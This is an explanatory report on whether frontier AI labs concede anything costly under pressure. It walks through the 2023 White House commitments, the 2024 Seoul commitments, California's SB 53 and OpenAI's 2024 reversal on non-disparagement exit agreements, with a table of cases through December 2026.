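# Concessions frontier AI labs have made under public and activist pressure

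## What counts as a concession and how to judge one

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok and now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Since 2023, each has promised or changed something after outsiders or its own employees pressed for it. The changes range from a clause in a severance contract to a public endorsement of slower AI development.

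Observers disagree about how to interpret this record. One interpretation is that labs concede only when doing so doesn't weaken their position against rivals in model capability, speed of development, revenue, capital or talent. Testing that claim requires a definition of "concession" that excludes changes the labs would have made anyway, and a way to judge how much a change weakens a lab's competitive position.

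### Who presses the labs, and for what

Governments do not always pressure labs to be more cautious. The White House has sought testing, outside audits and board oversight, but the Pentagon has pushed the other way. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "unfettered access" to Claude and rejected the limits Anthropic wanted on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal targeting.

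State attorneys general have narrower but firm authority over the labs. They enforce consumer law and supervise charities, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware have a say over OpenAI, which grew out of a nonprofit. Campaign groups lobby attorneys general and also run their own petitions and boycotts.

Employees also apply pressure, though not always to their employers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that staff had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. They wanted the government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without halting development. Because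 the signatories addressed the government, a lab could sympathise with them without changing anything.

Users can put pressure on labs by cancelling their subscriptions. MediaPost, a marketing trade publication, covered the QuitGPT boycott of 2026 alongside "Resist and Unsubscribe", a campaign against technology companies that work with the US immigration agency ICE. Scott Galloway, one of the campaign's leaders, hoped that even a small number of cancellations would reduce subscription growth and market value. Voters are the newest source of pressure. *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* (Gil, 2026) reported that communities across the United States passed measures to ban, pause or restrict new data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections.

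A demand gets its force from the sanctions that those applying pressure can impose on a company that refuses, such as a lawsuit, a blocked transaction, or the loss of staff or customers. How much customers can hurt a company is uncertain. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule 2021) puts Fruit of the Loom's lost sales at $50 million during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. But *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King 2013) cites research questioning whether many boycotts reduce revenue at all, and attributes the threat to the damage to a firm's public image.

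### What a concession is

A concession is a change that at least partly meets an outside or staff demand and that the company would probably not have made otherwise. Companies under attack often publicise their good works instead. McDonnell and King examined 221 cases of listed companies facing boycotts between 1990 and 2005, and counted each company's press releases about charity, the environment and similar causes. The average rose from about 2.4 in the six months before the boycott to about 3.4 in the six months after, and none of the later releases mentioned the boycott. Similarly, a lab that answered a complaint about child safety with a grant for science teaching would not have made a concession, because the grant would not address the complaint.

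Soule sorts the effects of protest on firms into concrete concessions, symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures. A deleted contract clause is a concrete concession. A chief executive's post agreeing that AI is moving too fast is hard to count as more than symbolic until the company changes some practice.

Obeying a law is not a concession, because the company has no choice. But a practice such as testing a model before release can begin as a concession and later become a legal duty. The White House commitments of 2023 were voluntary public promises, and breaking them carried no legal penalty in itself. The companies that signed them meant to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). State legislators have since begun to write legal duties of their own, and the sponsors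 of three such laws argued in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the need to protect the public had become more urgent. A bargain with an attorney general who has not yet sued still counts as a concession, because the company could have chosen to fight.

Announcing what the company already planned does not count either, though outsiders often can't tell whether it had. Two days after the midterms, OpenAI promised to limit its nondisclosure agreements with public officials and to cover the electricity and energy infrastructure costs of future data centres that it owns and operates, as Gil reported. A national framework takes more than two days to draft, so OpenAI must have started before the vote. It may have done so for its own reasons, and the framework is a concession to voters only if OpenAI prepared it because it saw the vote coming.

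A change made only for customers does not count as a concession. Labs often cut prices and restore popular features for commercial reasons. OpenAI's return of the GPT-4o model in August 2025 is a borderline case, because users campaigned for it publicly but OpenAI also had subscriptions to protect.

### Cause, cost and durability

Judging whether pressure caused a change requires knowing whether there was a demand, whether the change followed it, and what the company had planned beforehand. The order of events is weak evidence by itself. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) recounts how a shareholder group filed a resolution in 2011 urging McDonald's to give up foam cups. The resolution failed, yet McDonald's began using paper cups in its US stores within two years. The dates don't show whether the size of the vote persuaded the company or it was already moving away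 from foam.

It is much easier to judge whether a change was a concession when there is a record of what the company intended before. OpenAI proposed a restructuring plan in December 2024, so anyone can compare its later retreat with that plan. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) describes a reversal in which the policy itself was the evidence of what the company had intended.

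The cost of a concession is best judged by what the lab gave up, leaving aside what it avoided. In Joseph Luders's account of the American civil rights movement, which Turner and De Fazio summarise, a protest target's response depends on how it perceives the cost of the disruption and the cost of conceding. Suppose a lab gives way whenever disruption would hurt it more than conceding. If the harm it avoided were subtracted from the cost, every concession it made would count as cheap, and the claim that labs concede only what is cheap could never be false. A lab that drops a profitable contract to escape a ruinous lawsuit has made a costly concession, even if the decision was sensible.

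Some costs fall directly on competitive position:

- Speed: the lab delays training or releasing a model, and may fall behind in capability as a result.
- Revenue: it turns down a contract, or switches off something people pay for.
- Capital: it forgoes investment or accepts terms that investors dislike. OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026, which Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported, is at least a candidate.
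- Talent: it loses staff, or gives up a legal hold over them.

Reputation and paperwork make up the cheaper remainder: an awkward admission, a published report, a new committee.

A company can spend money on a commitment without weakening its competitive position. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk had signed a White House accord that provides for independent external auditors. Each company takes on the expense of an auditor, but none falls behind another signatory by doing so.

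A procedural commitment can also concede more than it appears to, depending on its terms. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A lab gives up more when an evaluator is free to publish than when the lab can withhold the findings, though a company could announce either arrangement as outside evaluation.

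A concession can also affect how a company responds to later demands. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) followed 300 large US firms from 1993 to 2009. Firms that activists targeted more often were more likely to set up a board committee on social responsibility or publish a report on it. They took these steps to defend themselves, but then became more receptive to later demands. The researchers suggest that one reason is that committees and reports give independent monitors more influence. It is unknown whether AI labs will follow the same path, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a new board committee commits a company to nothing.

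The remaining test is whether the change still holds. McDonnell and colleagues describe how Nike, after years of resisting complaints about sweatshops, adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999. Nike audited the factories more than six hundred times over the next five years, so there is a record of it following through. Anthropic's safety policy is a contrary example. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying certain potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

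The strength of a concession depends largely on who can enforce it. A contract or an agreement with an attorney general gives someone outside the company grounds to go to court, while a voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company sees reason to keep it. Some promises are too recent to judge. In December 2026, six companies agreed to each hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

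### Why refusals have to be counted

A list of mostly easy concessions doesn't by itself show that labs yield only on easy matters, because the demands may also have been mostly easy. Suppose campaigners made twenty demands that were easy for labs to meet and four that were hard, and the labs granted half of each. The list would contain ten easy concessions and two hard ones, even though difficulty had no influence on what the labs granted.

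A list of concessions can therefore count against the claim but cannot establish it. One well-documented concession that required a real sacrifice from a lab would refute the strict version, which includes the word "only". Support for the claim has to come from demands for such sacrifices that labs refused, and even then the reason for the refusal matters. Refusing was not the easy option for Anthropic when it rejected the Pentagon's terms, because the Pentagon had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", as Axios reported.

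Refusals are harder to find than concessions, because a letter that a lab ignored leaves less evidence than a policy it changed. McDonnell and King built their sample of boycotts from six national newspapers. They acknowledge that it probably leaves out boycotts with little or no coverage, and they think the targets of those boycotts likely didn't respond at all. McDonnell and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting every social-issue proposal that activist shareholders submitted to their 300 firms, along with each firm's response, so their data included the proposals firms fought as well as those they accepted. Nobody keeps a register like that for demands on AI labs, so any count of refusals is likely to be too low.

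### The competing answers

Sceptics hold that labs give up only what matters little to them. Others hold that labs give up things they value when the pressure is backed by a serious enough sanction. A third view, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes to leading AI developers, is that no lab can risk making concessions alone, though all of them might be able to do so together.

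This last view depends on separating unilateral concessions, which a lab makes whether or not its rivals do the same, from conditional ones, which it makes only if an agreement or a law also binds its rivals. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading labs could in theory slow their progress at any time, but the industry's proposals rest on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation. A lab's refusal to slow down unilaterally fits both the sceptics' view and this one. The two views differ only in what they predict labs will do once their rivals are bound.

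### Main cases, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Company | Demand | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | Fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | White House: safer development ahead of any law | Eight voluntary commitments |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies | British and South Korean governments: plans for handling severe risks | Promise to publish safety frameworks, policies on testing for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results |
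| May 2024 | OpenAI | Former staff: an end to exit agreements that barred criticism | Released most former staff from the terms |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | State attorneys general and campaigners: keep the nonprofit in control | Dropped the plan to end nonprofit control |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Users: bring back GPT-4o | Restored it for paying users |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Bereaved parents and officials: protect minors | Parental controls in ChatGPT |
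| January 2026 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Regulators and the public: stop Grok sexualising images of real people | Restrictions on image editing |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pentagon: unrestricted use of Claude | None; Anthropic refused |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Users and staff: limits on its Pentagon contract | Announced added contract language on surveillance |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Critics: end a policy said to sabotage researchers' work | Backed away from the policy |
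| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI | Staff, legislators and the public: act on the dangers of rapid AI development | Leaders endorsed pacing; OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026 |
| 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | White House: answer public fears about AI | Voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees |
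| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI | Voters and local communities: restrict data centres | Pledges on energy costs and nondisclosure agreements |
| 3 December 2026 | The six signatories of the September accord | White House: set dates for the accord | Auditors by 31 December; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |

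## The view that labs give up only what costs them nothing: the White House and Seoul commitments

Sceptics argue that a lab that slows down to be careful will lose customers to rivals that don't, so it will refuse any demand that would slow it. They expect it to agree only to promises too vague to bind it, things it already does, or rules that its rivals must follow as well.

### The argument from the race

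David Evan Harris worked at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), he told a US Senate subcommittee that voluntary self-regulation is a myth. His example was Facebook's 2018 decision to show users fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok supplied the viral videos instead, and Facebook and Instagram have since tried to win back the audience with similar videos. Harris concluded that when one technology company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one fills the gap.

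Facebook did make the change, and by Harris's account it lost ground to a competitor as a result. His example therefore doesn't quite support the view that companies make only concessions that don't hurt their business. It is better evidence that a change that does hurt their business won't last once a rival profits from it. Even that is uncertain, because TikTok might have grown just as fast if Facebook had changed nothing.

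Google's response to ChatGPT is stronger evidence. Harris attached to his testimony a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers. Google had technology much like ChatGPT, but fears of rogue chatbots and legal trouble had slowed it and other large companies. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Google's top lawyer told the executives who reviewed its products that the company was going ahead with a chatbot and would fast-track approvals through what he called a "green lane". The reviewers won a limited rollout, and Google agreed to call the chatbot an experiment. At Microsoft, a senior executive told staff that worrying about things they could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". If competition can weaken a company's own caution within days, that company seems unlikely to accept stricter limits from outsiders.

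Critics applied this reasoning to the commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, suggested in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) that the commitments' vagueness might reflect what the companies were willing to sign. Justin Kloczko argued in *The White House AI Guidelines*, written for the consumer rights group Consumer Watchdog, that the companies were already doing much of what they promised.

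Victor Menaldo, a political economist, argued in an interview with NPR (2023) that big companies like such agreements because established firms can shape the rules to their own benefit, while newcomers have no say. If he is right, signing was an advantage. But the White House commitments applied only to companies that signed them, so a newcomer could avoid any expense by staying out. Incumbents would gain only if governments later turned the pledges into rules that small companies couldn't afford. O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, for the Associated Press, that some experts and smaller competitors feared that outcome.

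Where Kloczko is right, the promise isn't a concession at all. The sceptics' case therefore depends on how much of the text was new to the companies and how much the new parts could have burdened them.

### How the White House commitments came about

By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had set off public fears about plagiarism and lost jobs. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of White House deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, reports that the administration responded in May by calling in the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It told them to come back in a month with ideas for rules for their industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might agree to.

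Bender's suspicion was therefore about right. The White House based the text on what the companies would accept, and administration officials defended the result as what was possible in a month. Brandie Nonnecke, then director of a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded."

The administration had little to threaten the companies with. President Biden said that AI would require new laws and oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*, but members of Congress were far from agreeing on any. Bender thought the White House turned to pledges because a divided Congress left it few other options. The companies had more reason to worry about other regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces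 US consumer law, opened an investigation of OpenAI that July, and the European Union was close to adopting its AI Act. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, which first appeared in The New York Times, described the pledges as partly an effort to forestall or shape legislation. A company that stayed out would have faced no penalty, though it would have risked embarrassment and the loss of some influence over later rules.

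The companies agreed to mild terms, but nobody had pressed them hard for stricter ones. One would expect the same result if labs give way in proportion to the pressure on them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges a "bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The signatories included both frontier labs and companies that mostly don't develop models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* criticises the White House for giving them all the same commitments, some of which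 had little to do with their business.

### The eight White House commitments

In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The companies therefore took on few new duties for the products they were already selling. The wording also left out any future model weaker than GPT-4. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, so a company behind the frontier was covered when it improved on its own best model, even if the new one was weaker than GPT-4.

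The commitment on testing is the most detailed. Companies promised internal and external red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its dangers) for every major release within scope. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models copying themselves, and bias. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already red-teamed their models before release, and that the commitment did not specify who would do the testing or how. At most, the commitment added a promise to bring in outside experts every time.

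In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien identified a larger gap, which is that the commitment's text doesn't explain how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could discover a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept this commitment. The companies also didn't promise to let outsiders test the final version, which may differ from the one those outsiders examined earlier in training.

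Companies agreed only to "work toward" sharing what they learned about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards. But they also promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and practices. The four founders had presumably begun planning it while they were negotiating with the White House. Amazon and Meta joined later. Membership put the companies at little competitive disadvantage, since the commitment did not require them to share the methods that made their models better.

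The security commitment covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with the right hardware can use to run it. Companies promised to restrict access to unreleased weights and to set up a programme for detecting insider threats. Any lab has reason to do this anyway, because a stolen model could help a competitor. The commitment also left companies free to publish weights deliberately, so Meta, which had released some of its most advanced models for anyone to download, could continue to do so.

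Companies also agreed to reward outsiders for reporting flaws in their AI systems. A company that already paid for reports of ordinary software bugs could comply by adding its AI systems to the same scheme.

Watermarking probably required the most new engineering. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, judged all the commitments except this one relatively easy to fulfil. Companies promised to mark AI-generated audio and visual content, and to build tools that could identify content from their own systems. The promise applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one. It also leaves out written text, although Ee and O'Brien note that technical barriers may explain this. Audio and visual content that people can readily tell is artificial, such as the default voices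 of AI assistants, is exempt too. Kloczko objected that the commitment exempts chatbots, but the exemption is narrower than that.

The commitment to public reporting could have hurt the companies competitively, because rivals can read the reports too. For each significant new release within scope, a company promised to publish the model's capabilities and limitations, its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Slaughter and May noted that several of the companies already published some of this and withheld the rest, citing competition and safety. The firm questioned whether the pledge would make them disclose more than they wanted to. Under the commitment, a company may leave out dangerous-capability findings that it would be irresponsible to publish, and in practice the company decides which findings qualify.

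The promise to prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy includes a pledge to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a company's products. This went against the industry's cuts to such teams at the time, which Nonnecke cited as a reason for scepticism. By September 2024, the teams Harris had worked on at Meta no longer existed. But the companies committed only "generally" to empowering these teams and promised no specific staff numbers or budget.

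Finally, the companies agreed to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, including cancer and climate change. Kloczko was surely right that they already promoted their products this way.

Overall, the sceptics' account fits the eight commitments well. Regular outside testing, fuller public reports and a shared forum probably went beyond what some signatories were doing, but it is hard to tell by how much. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends that companies publish a report six months after any such pledge, partly to show whether it had changed their behaviour. The White House did not ask for such a report, and the commitments never required a company to hold back a model, whatever its testing found.

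### Seoul and the promise to stop

Ten months later, companies made a promise that did go that far. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the sixteen signatories had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu.ai, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. More organisations joined later, according to a 7 February 2025 update to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

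Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; full text archived by AGORA), each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. The company also had to explain how it chose those thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable risk, and describe what it would do if a model reached a threshold. Each company agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below the threshold.

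Keeping that last promise could be very expensive. A lab may discover that a model is too dangerous only after paying to train it. If the lab then withholds the model, it loses the revenue it expected and gives rivals time to release something as good. The promise also covers development, so a lab might have to abandon a model partway through training and delay any later model meant to build on it. Investors who had funded that work would have less reason to fund the next round.

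The promise would also burden some companies more than others. The lab with the most capable model is likely to reach a dangerous threshold first, and its competitors could carry on until their own models reached theirs. The joint text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are pressing ahead, so any of the sixteen companies might have to keep its promise while the others continued. Anthropic added such an exception to its own policy in 2026.

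Sceptics can argue that companies in a race signed this because they didn't expect to have to stop. Each company sets its own thresholds and assesses whether its safeguards have kept the risk below them. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the text. It can change its approach as the science develops if it announces the change and gives reasons. It can also withhold details from the public if they would reveal too much sensitive commercial information for too little benefit to society. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging its compliance.

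These terms make the promise much less demanding than its wording suggests, though it still requires something. An insurer that covers a rare disaster takes on a real liability, even in years when the disaster doesn't happen. The weakness of the Seoul promise is that the company making it also decides whether the disaster has happened. The text limits this discretion slightly by stating that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a company ignored a clear threshold, critics could point to it. A company that wanted to avoid this could set its threshold very high or describe it in terms that nobody could measure.

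Some of the other Seoul terms were already established practice. Anna Makanju of OpenAI, in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), likened the commitments to the Preparedness Framework her company had adopted the year before. The government asked companies to publish frameworks only if they hadn't already. The Seoul text also repeats the substance of the eight White House commitments under the heading of "current best practices". For companies without a framework, however, the pledge meant new work by a fixed date, and anyone could check whether they had published one, which made it more definite than most of the White House commitments.

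Governments created most of the pressure behind the Seoul commitments by bringing companies together in public. Britain had held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and a third planned for France gave the companies a deadline. Some supporters expected laws to follow. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said governments would have to accompany the commitments with regulation, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for it.

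But the British government wasn't openly threatening anyone. When Computer Weekly asked the government's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). By then, Politico had reported that three of four leading developers had yet to provide the pre-release access to models they had agreed to at Bletchley.

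At Seoul, governments won a more demanding promise than the White House had, without any obvious increase in what they could do to companies that refused. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the size of a concession depends on the strength of the sanction. Sceptics have a simpler explanation, that companies will promise a great deal if they may never have to give anything up. Some companies may still have meant what they signed. The wording can't settle whether they did, and the real test comes when a lab has a valuable model that it can't make safe enough by its own standard.

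### Whether the pledges created a standard

Defenders of the commitments reply that a promise that is easy to keep at first can become harder to keep once other people start to use it. Nonnecke had been one of the critics, but less than a week after Tech Brew published her doubts, she defended the White House commitments in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023).

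Her main argument concerned the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The companies had promised testing and public reports, and she expected these to produce documents the agency could use as evidence. She also thought voluntary disclosure might achieve more than a law in the short term. A court had struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political ads, on the ground that it compelled speech. AI companies might raise the same objection to a law that made them open up their data and models, but could hardly raise it against their own promise.

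Nonnecke conceded that companies have financial reasons to write flattering reports about themselves. The commitments' vague wording is another difficulty. Regulators can punish a deceptive statement more easily if it is specific, and it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "work toward" sharing information or hadn't "generally" empowered its safety staff. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions before it could assess compliance. Outsiders can hold companies to a vague pledge, but they must first supply much of the precision themselves.

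Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly expected the Seoul commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The Seoul commitments were better suited to this than the White House ones because they required each company to publish its own standard.

The best evidence for the defenders is SB 53, a law on frontier AI that California enacted in 2025. According to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field and make the whole industry more accountable. Wiener wrote the bill, so he had some reason to stress that companies had already accepted its contents. But the legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy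 and Consumer Protection, clearly shows the bill's resemblance to the Seoul commitments.

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework has to describe:

- the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities;
- how it reduces the risks it finds, and how it reviews those measures when deciding whether to deploy a model;
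- its use of outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased model weights.

These duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, so the law doesn't support the fear that turning the pledges into rules would favour incumbents.

Under the law, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can now face a civil penalty, although the maximum is only $1 million. Part of what these companies had offered voluntarily is now a legal duty. This supports defenders of the voluntary commitments, at least to the extent that the earlier promises made the law easier to write and harder to oppose.

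Yet the race argument also predicts that labs can tolerate rules that apply equally to their competitors. And California adopted the less demanding parts of the Seoul commitments. As Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out, the law sets no minimum standard for a framework and doesn't require a company to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk it has identified. A company can drop one of its commitments by publishing an updated policy, though it must publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, much as the Seoul text had asked companies to give their reasons.

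SB 53 contains no equivalent of the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't control. A developer is legally bound by that promise only if it writes it into its own framework and leaves it there. Legislators could have gone further. Americans for Responsible Innovation contrasts SB 53 with the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators had passed by then, which barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

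## The view that pressure wins real changes: OpenAI's exit agreements

The governments that gathered pledges at the White House and in Seoul could withhold little from a company that refused. Labs depend more on their staff, regulators' permission and public trust. Some observers conclude that people who can withdraw any of these can win concessions that management did not want to make.

### Why a lab might have to give way

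Labs compete for staff, and a researcher who feels cheated can soon be working for a rival. Sceptics treat competition as the reason labs refuse concessions, but refusing can also put a lab at a competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI's staff had shown in November 2023 that they could overrule the people legally in charge. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon arranged to move to Microsoft and take most of the employees with him. The board reinstated him, and much of it then resigned. The employees who backed Altman weren't asking for more caution, so the episode isn't evidence of whether staff will use their power for that purpose.

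The main proponents of this view are former employees and groups that support whistleblowers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI "backed down in the face of media coverage" over its exit agreements, when the law gave its critics little protection. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also relied on publicity when they signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. A year later, two nonprofit watchdogs published "The OpenAI Files", a compilation of legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts, and used it to call for changes in how the company is led and held to account (Nolan, 2025). Compiling this material would have little point if exposure could not influence a company.

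Sayidali and colleagues claim that pressure worked in 2024 and that what OpenAI gave up was worth having. This doesn't commit them to thinking that pressure always works. They want a federal law because they doubt that publicity will protect the next employee who speaks up.

### What departing staff had to sign

Technology companies often pay employees partly in equity, a stake in the company earned over several years. Employees normally keep "vested" equity, the part they have already earned, even if they resign, so they tend to think of it as pay they have already received. In the spring of 2024, when OpenAI was worth about $80 billion, one person's vested equity could be worth millions of dollars.

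OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement containing a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company. Unlike a duty of confidentiality, which covers a company's secrets, such a clause can stop a former employee from giving an opinion about publicly known facts. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reproduces OpenAI's wording, which barred disparaging statements to "any third party" if they were reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation.

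In a letter included with the exit papers, OpenAI told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, which they had already earned. A company that wants this kind of silence can offer severance pay for it instead.

OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned because he no longer trusted the company's leadership to handle highly advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

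### Six days in May 2024

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) made the terms public in Vox on 17 May. The ban on criticism lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed breached it. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. The secrecy helps explain why the arrangement had lasted since 2019, because people who signed couldn't warn those who left after them.

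Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any of its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. He added that the company was already changing its exit papers and that former employees worried about their agreements could contact him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

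On 22 May Vox published leaked documents that made these explanations harder to believe. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* lists the executives who had reportedly signed them. Altman had signed papers from April 2023 that gave the company wide powers over employees' equity. Kwon and the head of human resources had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. The signatures make it unlikely that nobody in senior management knew about the terms, but they don't prove that Altman lied, since he may have signed without reading every clause.

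The documents also showed that OpenAI gave a seven-day deadline to some people who hesitated to sign. When one former employee turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that he wouldn't be allowed to sell it.

OpenAI gave way on 23 May, telling former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his units even though he had not signed. The company also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release most of those already bound by it.

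OpenAI reversed course six days after the first report, which makes the cause unusually clear. The main reason for doubt is Kwon's statement that a correction was under way before Vox published anything. OpenAI might have changed the agreements for future leavers without the publicity, although Lightcap had signed one with the old language as late as 29 April. But there is no sign that OpenAI had planned to release the people who had already signed. On 18 May Altman was still offering to deal with them one at a time. The leak came next, and by 23 May the company was releasing them as a group.

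It is harder to say whose pressure mattered most. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press. The news also caused an uproar inside OpenAI, where current employees had just learned that the company claimed the power to cancel their equity. When staff doubt the value of their equity, a company has to pay them more in cash or lose them. Reporting and staff anger probably worked together, since most employees learned of the threat from the reporting.

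However, the employees' own money was at stake, which limits what the episode can show about pressure on behalf of the public. In the same week Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Meeting his complaint would have meant moving people and computing power away from products, but OpenAI disbanded his team.

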